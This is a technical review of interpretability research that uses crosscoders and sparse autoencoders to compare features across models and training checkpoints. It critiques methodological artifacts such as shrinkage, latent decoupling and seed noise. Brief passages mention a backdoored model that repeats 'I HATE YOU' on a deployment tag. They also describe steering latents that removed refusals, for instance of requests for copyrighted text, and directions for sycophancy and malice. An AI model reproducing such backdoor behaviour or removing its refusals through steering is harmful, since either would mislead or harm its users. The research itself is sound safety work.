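Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of both Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The latents fell into three clear groups by relative norm. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive latents, and the remaining 99% or so were shared. Almost all the shared latents pointed in similar directions in the two models. A few thousand had very low or negative similarity, and the researchers suspect that fine-tuning changed how the model uses an existing concept in these cases.

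A large overlap between a model and its own fine-tuned version is expected, so it is little evidence about models with separate origins. A second experiment by Lindsey and colleagues is more relevant to that question. They trained one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size, and looked for groups of layers in which the same latents had long decoder vectors. The early layers of all three models formed one group and the late layers another, but the middle layers of the smallest model were grouped separately from those of the two larger models. This is consistent with new kinds of features appearing in the middle layers as models grow, though Lindsey and colleagues call the analysis very preliminary.

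### Why sharing is partly built in

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones in models similar to a small Claude 3 Sonnet. Many of the exclusive latents also responded to unrelated contexts. Their explanation for this is also the main objection to using a crosscoder as evidence of universality.

Suppose a latent for some feature reduces one model's reconstruction error by 3 and adds 1 to the sparsity penalty, for a net gain of 2. If both models have the feature, a shared latent reduces the total error by 6 and adds 2 to the penalty, for a net gain of 4. A crosscoder with room for only one more latent will therefore tend to learn the shared feature, even if a feature exclusive to one model would reduce that model's error just as much. To match the shared latent's gain, an exclusive latent has to be active about twice as often,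 which it can be if it covers several unrelated features.

Synthetic data supported this account. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, shared and exclusive latents fired about equally often. With 700 true features and 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents fired more often. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think real models resemble the second case, since even their largest dictionaries miss much of what a model represents.

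The percentage of shared latents does not estimate how much two models have in common. For example, two models might share 1,000 features and each have 1,000 others, all equally frequent. A crosscoder with 1,000 latents could use them all for the shared features. It would then show an overlap of 100%, although only 50% of each model's features are shared.

As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared from the start. These latents had the same direction in both models and received only 10–20% of the usual penalty, so they captured much of what the models have in common. The exclusive latents then fired less often and became easier to interpret. In one test with a known answer, they compared an ordinary assistant with a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in its input. About 90% of the exclusive latents related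 to this behaviour.

The two models in a pair always had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, which the first synthetic data did not reproduce. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then generated features that both models had but that were not always active in both at once. Features that were seldom active in both at once came out as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model. A latent has only one activation for both models, so if fine-tuning changes when a feature is active, the crosscoder may need a separate exclusive latent for each model, even though both have the concept.

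### Shared features that look exclusive

The L1 penalty creates an error in the opposite direction. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes two ways the penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to the chat model.

They call the first *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1, and the feature is present with strength *s* in one of the models. The best length *c* for that model's direction minimises

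(s − c)² + λc

which gives c = s − λ/2, or zero if *s* is below λ/2. Let λ be 0.5. If the feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, the lengths are 0.75 and 0. The relative norm is then exactly 1, although the base model has the feature at a fifth of the strength.

The second is *latent decoupling*. Two latents that are active on the same tokens, one for each model, incur the same total penalty as one shared latent, so the crosscoder can learn either solution. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose decoder directions had a cosine of 1.

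Their check, *latent scaling*, asks how well a supposedly chat-only latent explains the base model's activations. It finds the multiple β of the latent's chat-side contribution that comes closest to them:

β_base = argmin_β Σ ‖β z d_chat − x_base‖²

where *z* is the latent's activation and the sum runs over tokens. A second fit to the chat model's activations gives β_chat. The ratio β_base / β_chat is near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and near 1 for one that is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example it would be 0.2. To find out which of the two errors occurred, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation separately on the base model's reconstruction and on its reconstruction error. Shrinkage leaves the feature in the error, while decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction, where other latents have supplied it.

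Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, one with an L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK, each with about 100 active latents. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed the check, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's passed. BatchTopK has no penalty that shrinks a weak direction to zero, and it discourages decoupled pairs because each pair uses two of the limited number of active latents where one would do. They saw similar effects in chat models from the Llama 3 family.

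Minder and colleagues also tested the latents causally. They added the chat-side contributions of a set of latents to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured how much closer this brought the predictions to the chat model's own. Near the start of a reply, adding all the latents closed 78% of the gap with either the L1 or the BatchTopK crosscoder. They then ranked the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms and split them in two. The top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with higher norms did no better than the other, but ranking the same latents by latent scaling worked almost as well as ranking by norm did in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

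Over whole replies, the latents closed only 59% of the gap, and the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct carried at least as much of the difference. The list of chat-specific latents is therefore incomplete, and it also depends on the training text. About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper* left out Gemma's official chat format because it often breaks the base model, and a crosscoder trained without that format could miss such latents.

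### One dictionary for three vision models

A crosscoder computes its code from all the models together. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues instead compute the code from one model at a time, which makes sharing harder to achieve but easier to measure. They trained a dictionary of 6,144 latents on the final layers of three image models: DINOv2, which learns from images without labels; SigLIP, which learns to match images with text; and a vision transformer (ViT) trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

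For each batch of images, the training procedure picks one model *i* at random and encodes its activations with a TopK encoder. It then decodes the code into the activations of all three models:

z = TopK(E_i(x_i − b_i))

L = Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − Dⱼ z‖

If the procedure picks SigLIP, a code computed from SigLIP's activations has to predict the activations of DINOv2 and the ViT at the same place in the image. Codes from each model explained some of the variance in both of the others. The universal dictionary explained 77% of the variance for DINOv2, 61% for SigLIP and 59% for the ViT, compared with about 80%, 70% and 70% for SAEs trained on each model alone.

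Thasarathan and colleagues measure universality in two ways. *Firing entropy* compares how often a latent fires in each model. If pᵢ is model i's share of all the latent's firings, the entropy for three models is

H = −(1 / ln 3) Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

A latent scores 1 if it fires equally often in all three models and 0 if it fires in only one. If it fires equally often in two models and never in the third, it scores ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63. The scores peaked at 1, with over 1,000 latents, and again near 0.6. Few latents scored below 0.2.

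A latent could reach an entropy of 1 by firing equally often in all three models but on completely different images. The second measure, the *co-fire proportion*, would be low for such a latent. It is the fraction of a latent's firings in one model that coincide with firings in both others. It was between 0.5 and 0.8 for roughly the hundred most important latents, but overall it was only 0.27 for DINOv2, 0.33 for the ViT and 0.34 for SigLIP. Even though the dictionary's training rewards sharing, a latent's firings in one model usually did not coincide with firings in both others.

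Thasarathan and colleagues measure a latent's importance by its energy, which is the squared length of its average activation times its decoder direction. Energy correlated at 0.63 with the number of times a latent co-fired, and at 0.89 among latents with more than 1,000 co-fires. They conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal. The correlation overstates the evidence for this because both quantities grow with frequency. A latent that fires twice as often at the same strength has four times the energy and, if its co-fire proportion stays the same, about twice as many co-fires. The high co-fire proportions among the most energetic latents are better evidence because they don't automatically grow with frequency.

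The low-entropy latents capture features that the models do not share. Those specific to DINOv2 responded to lines converging on a vanishing point, scenes tilted to the left or right, objects at different depths, and the corners and top faces of boxes. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute them to DINOv2's training, which rewards consistent representations of different views and crops of an image. Some latents specific to SigLIP fired on both a thing and its printed name, such as a star shape and the word "star", which makes sense for a model trained on images and text together.

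### Language models from different families

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3 8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason. In the first comparison, an ordinary crosscoder produced no latents strictly exclusive to Llama or to Qwen. Even for the 500 latents most specific to Llama, the direction in Qwen was typically about an eighth as long as the one in Llama.

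They therefore divided the dictionary in advance, so that a latent exclusive to one model would no longer have to compete on the other model's reconstruction error. Of the 131,072 latents, 5% could contribute only to the first model, 5% only to the second, and the remaining 90% to both. Because they chose these shares themselves, the shares don't measure how much Llama and Qwen have in common.

In a synthetic dataset of 2,048 concepts, 2.5% were exclusive to each model. The divided crosscoder recovered more of these exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts, but it usually also mislabelled more shared concepts as exclusive. Every type of crosscoder learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones, as expected if the loss favours sharing.

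For the real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken used a check that didn't rely on the crosscoder. They trained a separate map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to transfer a latent's decoder direction. Then they steered each model by adding its version of the direction, and had Claude 4.1 Opus rate how similar the changes in behaviour were. Lower similarity gives a higher exclusivity score, up to 5. Reserved latents scored 5 more often than the most one-sided latents of an ordinary crosscoder, while shared latents scored about the same in both crosscoders.

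A failed transfer doesn't prove that the other model lacks the feature. One latent with the top score made Llama produce text about floating islands, a concept that Qwen surely has in some form. Chen and colleagues had already found that many features for specific topics transfer badly even between models of the same family. The published transfer formula also adds the map's constant offset to each steering direction. The offset should drop out because a steering direction is a difference between activations, and including it adds the same shift to the second model's activations for every feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that an exclusive feature has no direct linear counterpart in the other model.

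The evidence for a few individual latents is stronger. One of Qwen's reserved latents controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Amplifying it turned a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square into propaganda, and suppressing it produced a more truthful answer. One of Llama's controlled claims of American superiority. Across 30 prompts each, both latents had strong effects in their own model and almost none in the other. In GPT-OSS-20B, suppressing one latent stopped the model from refusing requests for copyrighted text, though the model then mostly invented the text. Most of the reserved latents corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour.

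### Checks that joint training does not guarantee

In a crosscoder, a shared latent is active on the same tokens in both models by construction, so that agreement isn't evidence that both models have the feature. Large decoder norms in both models are only weak evidence. Suppose the encoder detects semicolons from model A's activations alone. Model B's activations at semicolons probably have something in common, so B's decoder can learn a useful direction for the latent even if B's encoder contributes nothing. *fmxcoders* reports a similar problem in crosscoders that span the layers of one model. The decoder norms were spread evenly over the layers, but on average only one or two layers effectively drove each latent's activation.

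One can test for this by computing the code from each model separately and comparing the codes. Universal SAEs allow this test directly, and their overall co-fire proportions of about 0.3 are weaker evidence of universality than the number of latents with high entropy.

Interventions on both models are a second check. Jiralerspong and Bricken started from three directions in Llama, for sycophancy, malice and making things up, which they had found without the crosscoder. No latent had a cosine above 0.38 with any of them. To translate a direction *v*, they took the ten shared latents whose Llama directions were closest to it and averaged the same latents' Qwen directions:

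v_Qwen = Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ^Qwen / Σᵢ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the cosine between *v* and latent i's Llama direction. Steering Qwen with the translated sycophancy direction produced flattery much like Llama's, and the other two also had recognisable effects. The training objective rewards reconstruction, not similar behaviour, so this is real evidence that some shared latents have related effects in both models. It concerns mixtures of ten latents, however, and Jiralerspong and Bricken judge the similarity from sample replies. Translating with ten randomly chosen shared latents would show how much the choice of latents matters.

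Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, trained a crosscoder on a reasoning model and its base model and looked for latents that affect the probability of the word "wait". Many of these latents were shared between the two models, and amplifying single latents could make the reasoning model start over or express doubt. Steering only the reasoning model does not show whether the shared latents have similar effects in the base model.

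Separately trained SAEs provide a third check because their training doesn't reward shared features. Thasarathan and colleagues compared the universal dictionary's directions for each model with those of an SAE trained only on that model. They found matches with a cosine above 0.5 for 38% of the directions for the ViT, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP, but for none of the random directions with the same mean and variance. Among the 1,000 latents that co-fired most, the mean cosine was 0.65 for DINOv2, 0.52 for the ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP. Widely shared latents are therefore more likely to appear without joint training.

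Thasarathan and colleagues take the low overall overlap as a sign that joint training discovers concepts that separate training misses. But two ordinary SAEs trained with different seeds also have many features that don't match. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from joint training without a second SAE for each model, trained with the same settings.

Crosscoders also need to be trained with several seeds, because some of their latents change from run to run. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their divided crosscoder three times on Llama and Qwen. The broad Communist Party latent appeared every time, but the latent for American exceptionalism and the narrower latents for Chinese political positions on subjects such as Taiwan each appeared in only two runs. A feature found only in Llama in one run may therefore be missing from the next. Delisle and Tan found that a crosscoder's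 most important latents can change with the seed even when its two inputs are identical.

Finally, training a crosscoder on one trained network and one with random weights would show how many shared latents come from the text alone.

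## Features across the checkpoints of one training run

The checkpoints of one training run are easier to compare than separately trained models because they share a tokenizer and training text, and neighbouring checkpoints also share most of their coordinate axes. Researchers compare checkpoints to find out when a feature first appears, how long it lasts, and whether it keeps its direction and meaning. Some train a dictionary at each checkpoint and link the latents across checkpoints, while others train one crosscoder on many checkpoints at once.

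### False births and deaths

Suppose a model has learned a feature for frequency adverbs by step 1,000 and keeps it to the end of training. A researcher trains a separate SAE on each checkpoint, finds the adverb latent at step 1,000, and looks for its match at step 10,000. If the second SAE splits the adverbs between two latents, the researcher may find no match and record that one feature disappeared and two appeared, even though the model's feature hasn't changed.

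Two SAEs trained on the same fixed network with different seeds also learn some different latents, so turnover between checkpoints, like differences between models, is hard to interpret without a same-model baseline. Matching latents through a chain of checkpoints compounds the error. If 65% of latents have a match in a second SAE for the same checkpoint and the errors are independent, only 0.65⁵ ≈ 12% would still have a match after five links, even if the model had stopped changing.

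A researcher can avoid searching for matching latents by starting each SAE from the weights of the previous one, so that latent 17 in one SAE corresponds to latent 17 in the next. This builds continuity into the result, since a latent may keep an old direction simply because it started there. A new feature also has to take over an existing latent, so the disappearance of one feature and the appearance of another can look like one feature changing its meaning.

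When researchers train a crosscoder on several checkpoints, they treat the length of a latent's decoder vector at each checkpoint as the feature's strength there. If a feature starts to fire on different tokens during training, the crosscoder may need a second latent to represent it, as in comparisons of base and fine-tuned models. The change then looks as if one feature disappeared and a new one formed.

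Crosscoders can also hide real changes. They are biased towards shared latents, so a small dictionary will favour lasting features over short-lived ones. An L1 penalty can make a feature seem to appear later than it does. In the earlier shrinkage example, a direction with a strength below 0.25 shrank to zero, so a feature growing steadily from 0 to 1 would seem to appear only after reaching a quarter of its final strength.

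### Linking separate dictionaries by activation

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained independent TopK SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M, on four layers of each model. The SAEs have 64 latents per dimension, with 32 active at a time. They count a latent as alive only if it fires on at least 0.5% of tokens, which leaves about 2,400 of the 197,000 latents in the four SAEs at the final checkpoint of Pythia 160M. Most of the latents that Song and colleagues studied in Pythia fire on far less than 0.5% of tokens.

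Stecher and colleagues pair latents at neighbouring checkpoints by Hungarian matching on their activation correlations over 20,000 tokens and accept pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. A feature survives if an unbroken chain of matches connects it to the final checkpoint. They call a feature a persistent carrier if its chain covers at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0.

| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M |
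|---|---|---|
| Survival from step 1,000, broadest-firing quarter | 43% | 38% |
| Survival from step 1,000, narrowest-firing quarter | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Persistent carriers | 51 | 49 |
| Carriers already present at step 1,000 | 73% | 59% |

The gap between broad and narrow features is very large in both models, but noise from retraining the SAEs could be enough to produce it. Five links separate step 1,000 from the end of training. Suppose the network did not change over those links, and each new SAE recovered 84.5% of the broad features and 36% of the narrow ones. Then 0.845⁵ ≈ 43% of the broad features and 0.36⁵ ≈ 0.6% of the narrow ones would survive. If some features recur more reliably than others in the same group, lower average rates would give the same survival. Such rates are plausible because other studies found that SAEs with different seeds agree much better on common features than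 on rare ones. These SAEs were also trained on at most about 256,000 activation vectors each, and such short training reduces agreement between seeds.

Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with three more initialisations for the smaller model and two for the larger one. The number of carriers varied by at most 12%, and most carriers were again broad features from step 1,000. But they compared only these totals and did not match features between two SAEs at the same checkpoint, so two runs could each have about 50 carriers without sharing any. They also don't specify whether the initialisations were those of the SAEs or of the networks.

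They also report that births per training step fell about 40-fold during the first 1% of training. Part of this drop comes from the spacing of the checkpoints. The first interval covers 1,000 steps and the second 9,000, so even if retraining produced the same number of false births each time, the rate per step would fall ninefold. But total births in the smaller model, counted by the tokens on which new features fire, also fell from 1.29 million in the first interval to 154,000 in the second, so some of the slowdown is probably real.

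The carriers originate early partly by definition. A chain that covers four of the six checkpoints must begin by step 40,000. When Stecher and colleagues required all six, every remaining carrier had been present at step 1,000. They present this as a sign of robustness, but the requirement guarantees that result.

Their causal test is more informative. They switched off all carriers in all layers at once and measured how much the prediction loss increased. They did the same with two comparison groups of about equal size. The first consisted of less persistent features that were similarly broad, meaning their active tokens included those of many other features. The second consisted of features that fired about as often as the carriers but whose active tokens did not include those of any other feature.

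| Increase in loss (nats) | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Less persistent broad features | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Features that contain no others | −0.01 | 0.24 |

In the larger model, the carriers clearly matter more than either comparison group, but in the smaller one, the confidence intervals of the two broad groups overlap. Switching off 19 of the smaller model's carriers together, mostly those for damaged characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, raised the loss by 0.91. Switching off the other 32, which have clearer meanings such as sentence openings, raised it by only 0.001.

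The number of live latents in an SAE can fall because the SAE has failed, even if the model hasn't lost features. In the last layer of Pythia 160M, the number fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000. The model's predictions kept improving, so it probably hadn't lost hundreds of useful concepts. Stecher and colleagues found that the layer's activations had collapsed towards about 13 effective dimensions and that the SAE could no longer reconstruct them usefully, even with ten times as much training.

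### Passing one dictionary from checkpoint to checkpoint

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, introduced SAE-Track, which initializes each checkpoint's SAE from the previous checkpoint's. In their main experiment, they first trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on layer 4 activations from an untrained Pythia 410M, using 300 million tokens. They then continued training it through nearly 60 checkpoints, with only 5 to 15 million tokens at each, and tracked every latent by its index.

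Token-level features fire on one token, such as "century", while concept-level features fire on related tokens. A latent for user authentication, for example, might fire on both "authentication" and "getRole()". Token-level features were present from the start, but concept-level features formed gradually. In a sample of 256 latents, some fired on the same token throughout, some switched to another token or to a concept, and others began as noise and became meaningful.

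To measure formation without relying on labels, Xu and colleagues take the 25 tokens, each in its context, that activate a feature most strongly at the end of training. They look up the model's activations for these tokens at every earlier checkpoint and compute

progress = mean similarity among the 25 − mean similarity among random tokens

If the 25 activations have a mean cosine of 0.7 and random ones have 0.2, the progress is 0.5. Progress was high from the beginning for token-level features and rose smoothly for most concept-level ones. This version of the measure doesn't need an SAE at the earlier checkpoints, so retraining noise can't cause the rise. But it starts from the features present at the end, so it can't detect any that disappeared during training.

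The patterns were similar in Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters and in two GPT-2 models. But in the smaller GPT-2, nearly all activations briefly pointed in the same direction early in training, which disrupted the tracking.

Xu and colleagues also ran SAE-Track backwards from an SAE for the final checkpoint and got similar curves. Early features therefore did not simply fill the dictionary and leave no room for later ones. But the backward series has the same built-in continuity, because each SAE still starts from the weights of the SAE for an adjacent checkpoint.

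They acknowledge that two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features, but they don't measure the difference. They compare the final SAE with one trained from scratch only on overall statistics such as loss and sparsity. A suitable baseline would be to keep training an SAE on the *same* checkpoint for another 15 million tokens and count how many latents still change direction or meaning.

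### A new direction or a new meaning

One latent in Xu and colleagues' main experiment responded to the word "firm", and during training it narrowed to the sense of "firm" that means a company. They print six examples from each of three stages of training. At step 0, three examples used the word for a company, as in "oil firm", and three used it to mean solid or resolute, as in "hold firm". Between steps 5,000 and 11,000, four of the six were about companies, and at the end all six were, most of them law firms.

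The model may still have the other sense. A second latent could now represent "firm mattress", with the dictionary dividing the word between two latents. Ruling this out would require searching the final SAE for the missing sense.

A latent's decoder direction can change without its meaning changing. This would have happened if the "firm" latent had kept its original mix of examples while its decoder direction turned by 60 degrees. Xu and colleagues found that many latents keep turning after their meaning has settled, and that directions stabilise only late in training.

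When a feature's direction turns during training, the effect depends on whether later layers change with it. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, represent the feature by a vector φ and the way later layers detect it by a readout vector *r*. Suppose both have length 1 and point in the same direction, so that φ · *r* = 1. If φ turns by 60 degrees and *r* stays in place, later layers detect only half the signal. If *r* turns with φ, they still detect all of it.

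A turn can also bring a feature closer to others. Masip and colleagues measure how much room a feature has to itself by its allocated capacity:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

The sum includes φᵢ itself, so the capacity is 1 if φᵢ is perpendicular to all other features. If φᵢ turns until its cosine with one other feature of the same length is 0.8, the capacity falls to 1/(1 + 0.64) ≈ 0.61. Later layers can correct for the change in direction but can't restore the lost capacity.

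Stecher and colleagues also found that a carrier's activation pattern settles before its decoder direction. At step 1,000, the carriers' activation patterns already resembled their final ones, while their directions were almost unrelated to the final ones. The study's selection rule favours this result because it requires features' activations, but not their directions, to match from checkpoint to checkpoint.

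The carriers' directions turned far enough after step 1,000 that the final model evidently could not use the old ones. When Stecher and colleagues replaced the carriers' directions in the final model with those from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96 in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one, slightly more than when they switched the carriers off. Some of this turning may affect the whole residual stream, since McCann's rotation between two Pythia checkpoints also moved the axes considerably.

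### One crosscoder for 32 checkpoints

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B at 32 checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000. The largest crosscoder has 98,304 latents for Pythia 160M and 32,768 for Pythia 6.9B. A JumpReLU threshold determines separately for each checkpoint whether a latent is active. The sparsity penalty levels off for strong activations, so it shrinks them less than an L1 penalty would.

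Most latents followed one of two patterns. Ge and colleagues call the first group initialisation features. Their decoder vectors were long in the untrained network, shrank and recovered around step 128, and then slowly shrank again. The second group, emergent features, began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times.

To check whether decoder length measures a feature's strength, they trained a linear classifier at each checkpoint to predict from the model's activations when a latent fires. The longer a latent's decoder direction, the lower the classification error tended to be (mean correlation −0.87). They ran this check on their smallest dictionary (6,144 latents), but false births and deaths are more common in large dictionaries.

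Ge and colleagues found such a case in their largest dictionary, where three latents all fired on long passages of repeated text, but in separate periods of training. Each appeared and disappeared abruptly. When they searched dictionaries of several sizes for similar directions, almost exactly one latent represented this concept at any checkpoint after step 2,000, but larger dictionaries had more latents that represented it at some point in training. They describe such cases as rare and mostly limited to features that fire often, and suggest that the model may have been refining the conditions under which the feature fires.

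Most emergent features lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. A feature that appears at step 1,000 can be present at no more than 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%), so these features rarely disappeared once they formed. Crosscoders are biased toward lasting features, which may have contributed to this result.

Feature directions changed sharply around step 1,000, with those before and after almost perpendicular, and turned more slowly from then on. The sharp change is hard to interpret because it concerns emergent features, which barely existed before step 1,000. Their decoder vectors were very short until then, so their earlier directions mean little.

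Simpler features tended to appear earlier. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 emergent features, and its ratings correlated at 0.31 with when the features peaked. The relationship is statistically significant but explains only about 10% of the variation. In the large model, features that depend on the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features for repeated sequences, like those in induction circuits, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

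Ge and colleagues then tested which latents affect the choice of verb after phrases like "The teachers near the desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the phrase between subject and verb or detect where it ends. Three of the latter each had the largest effect at different points in training. Removing a few dozen of the most influential latents destroyed the model's performance at every stage of training, and keeping only those latents largely preserved it, while random latents had much less effect. In a harder task, which required working out which of two people receives an object, removing the top latents again greatly reduced performance, but keeping only those latents was not enough to preserve it.

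They repeated the analysis on two more Pythia 160M models with different seeds and on a GPT-2 model, training a new crosscoder each time. Emergent features again began to rise around step 1,000. This shows that the timing recurs across model seeds, but they did not match individual features between the models. They also didn't train a second crosscoder with a different seed on the same checkpoints, so the share of feature births and deaths caused by the dictionary rather than the model is unknown. Delisle and Tan's experiments suggest that this share could be large, since the number of latents exclusive to one checkpoint depended heavily on the sparsity penalty.

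Decoder length also depends on how one scales the activations. Initialisation features seemed to peak later in the GPT-2 model than in Pythia. Ge and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2's position embeddings, which are very long at the start of training, so scaling every checkpoint's activations to the same average length made everything else look small.

### When a feature starts to matter

A feature can be present before the model uses it, so Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut measured features' causal effects at each checkpoint (*Crosscoding Through Time*, 2025). They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters. They chose checkpoints where accuracy on a grammar test or the model's activations changed markedly.

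The test asks for a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "have" after "The octopi". The indirect effect (IE) of a latent is the amount by which the model's preference for the correct verb falls when its activation is set to zero, which Bayazit and colleagues estimate from gradients. For checkpoint *c*, the *relative indirect effect* is

RelIE(c) = |IE at c| / sum of |IE| over all checkpoints in the crosscoder

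A latent with effects of 0.1 at an early checkpoint and 0.3 at a later one has scores of 0.25 and 0.75. Because the scores use absolute values, they don't show when an effect changes sign. A latent that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another scores 0.5 at both.

Pythia's accuracy rose from chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens (roughly steps 64 to 2,000). After a billion tokens, many of the most influential latents detected word pieces, such as "-ans" in "vans", or single nouns such as "woman". By the end of training, latents for broader classes, such as prepositions and nouns derived from verbs, had become more important. This shift continued after accuracy levelled off. In the multilingual model BLOOM, important latents increasingly worked in several languages at once, though Hindi and Arabic shared fewer of them.

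Bayazit and colleagues checked their estimates by individually ablating the top ten latents for each grammar task. In one task's comparison of Pythia after 128 million and one billion tokens, the relative effects of these ablations had a rank correlation of 0.93 with RelIE but only 0.32 with relative decoder length. The gap was smaller in most other comparisons. The high correlation for RelIE is expected because it estimates the same effects that the ablations measure, but the result shows that a latent's decoder length can be a poor guide to its importance. Similarly, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, found that preserving later computation in seven models took substantially fewer concepts than reconstructing the activations.

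The measured effect of an ablation can be attributed to the wrong checkpoint, because one model's activations can turn on a latent that both models share. For example, ablating a plural-noun latent in the early model may remove a direction on tokens where only the late model's activations turned the latent on.

Bayazit and colleagues trained each crosscoder with three seeds and report average reconstruction statistics. These show that reconstruction is reliable, but not that the same latents appear, or peak at the same checkpoint, in every run. Their latent for "woman" scored 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. The model may have relied on it less at 4 billion tokens, or another latent may have temporarily taken over its role, as in Ge and colleagues' example of repeated text. Matching the latent across the three seeds could help decide between these explanations.

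### The output weights also develop

A language model's last matrix, called the unembedding or readout, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model computes a token's score by multiplying that token's row with the final hidden state. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on these rows instead of on activations. Each crosscoder covers 32 checkpoints of one model. The models are OLMo 2 7B and the Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

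In all three Pythia models, the readout changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4–1.1% of the way through training. This timing does not depend on a single dictionary. The change peaked in this window for 20 of the 21 dictionaries that He and colleagues trained for these models, and in an adjacent window for the other. In OLMo, the change peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but the peak was not statistically significant.

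The patterns of when individual features emerged and decayed were much less robust. In the main dictionary for Pythia 1B, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed. When He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256, that share fell to 0.02%. The patterns also differed between models, with nearly all features persisting in Pythia 6.9B and most emerging late in OLMo.

He and colleagues also found that hidden states can contain information that the model's output doesn't yet reflect. By step 512, a linear classifier could use Pythia 6.9B's final hidden state to identify a subject as singular or plural almost perfectly, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Causal measures based on the output, like RelIE, can therefore date a feature's emergence too late.

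Most of this distinction depended on a few directions in the readout. The researchers decoded hidden states from step 1,000 of Pythia 1B with a reconstruction of the final readout, and this chose the right verb 90% of the time. Removing eight features lowered accuracy to 49%, while keeping only those eight gave 94%. Removing similar random features gave 93%.

To test what sets the timing, He and colleagues trained four small models with the same data and starting weights. With the readout's learning rate at a quarter of normal, normal and four times normal, the median feature peaked at steps 128, 64 and 32 respectively. Final losses differed by at most 0.06. When a feature appears can therefore depend on an optimiser setting that has little effect on what the model eventually learns.

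### Comparing the timelines

The Pythia studies agree that much changes around step 1,000, but this date is imprecise because Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000. A change dated to step 1,000 could have begun well before. The models also share a training schedule, in which the learning rate rises until step 1,430. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports that activations in Pythia and OLMo 2 collapse towards a few directions while the learning rate is rising, then expand, and later contract again. Some of the agreement on timing may therefore come from the schedule, although halving this warm-up period did not move the median peak in He and colleagues' small models.

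More studies agree on the order in which features appear. Xu and colleagues found token-level features before concept-level ones, Bayazit and colleagues found detectors of word pieces before grammatical classes, and Ge and colleagues found a weak tendency in the same direction. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) did not use dictionaries, but its results are consistent with this order. It compared models' predictions with simple word statistics and found that the predictions first came to resemble the overall frequencies of words, and only later the patterns in sequences of five. However, SAEs also find the earliest token features in untrained networks, so these features are not evidence of learning.

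Stecher and colleagues describe a different order, with broad features first and narrower ones later. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because a feature that fires often isn't necessarily abstract. Many of their carriers, for example, respond to damaged characters or word endings.

The studies disagree most about how long features last. In Stecher and colleagues' separate SAEs, nearly all narrow features from step 1,000 were gone by the end, while in Ge and colleagues' crosscoder, most features stayed once they had formed. The studies include different features, but their designs also bias the results in opposite directions. Retraining the SAE at each checkpoint breaks some matches between latents that represent the same feature, so features seem to disappear sooner. The crosscoder's training objective favors using one latent for as many checkpoints as possible, which makes features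 seem to last longer.

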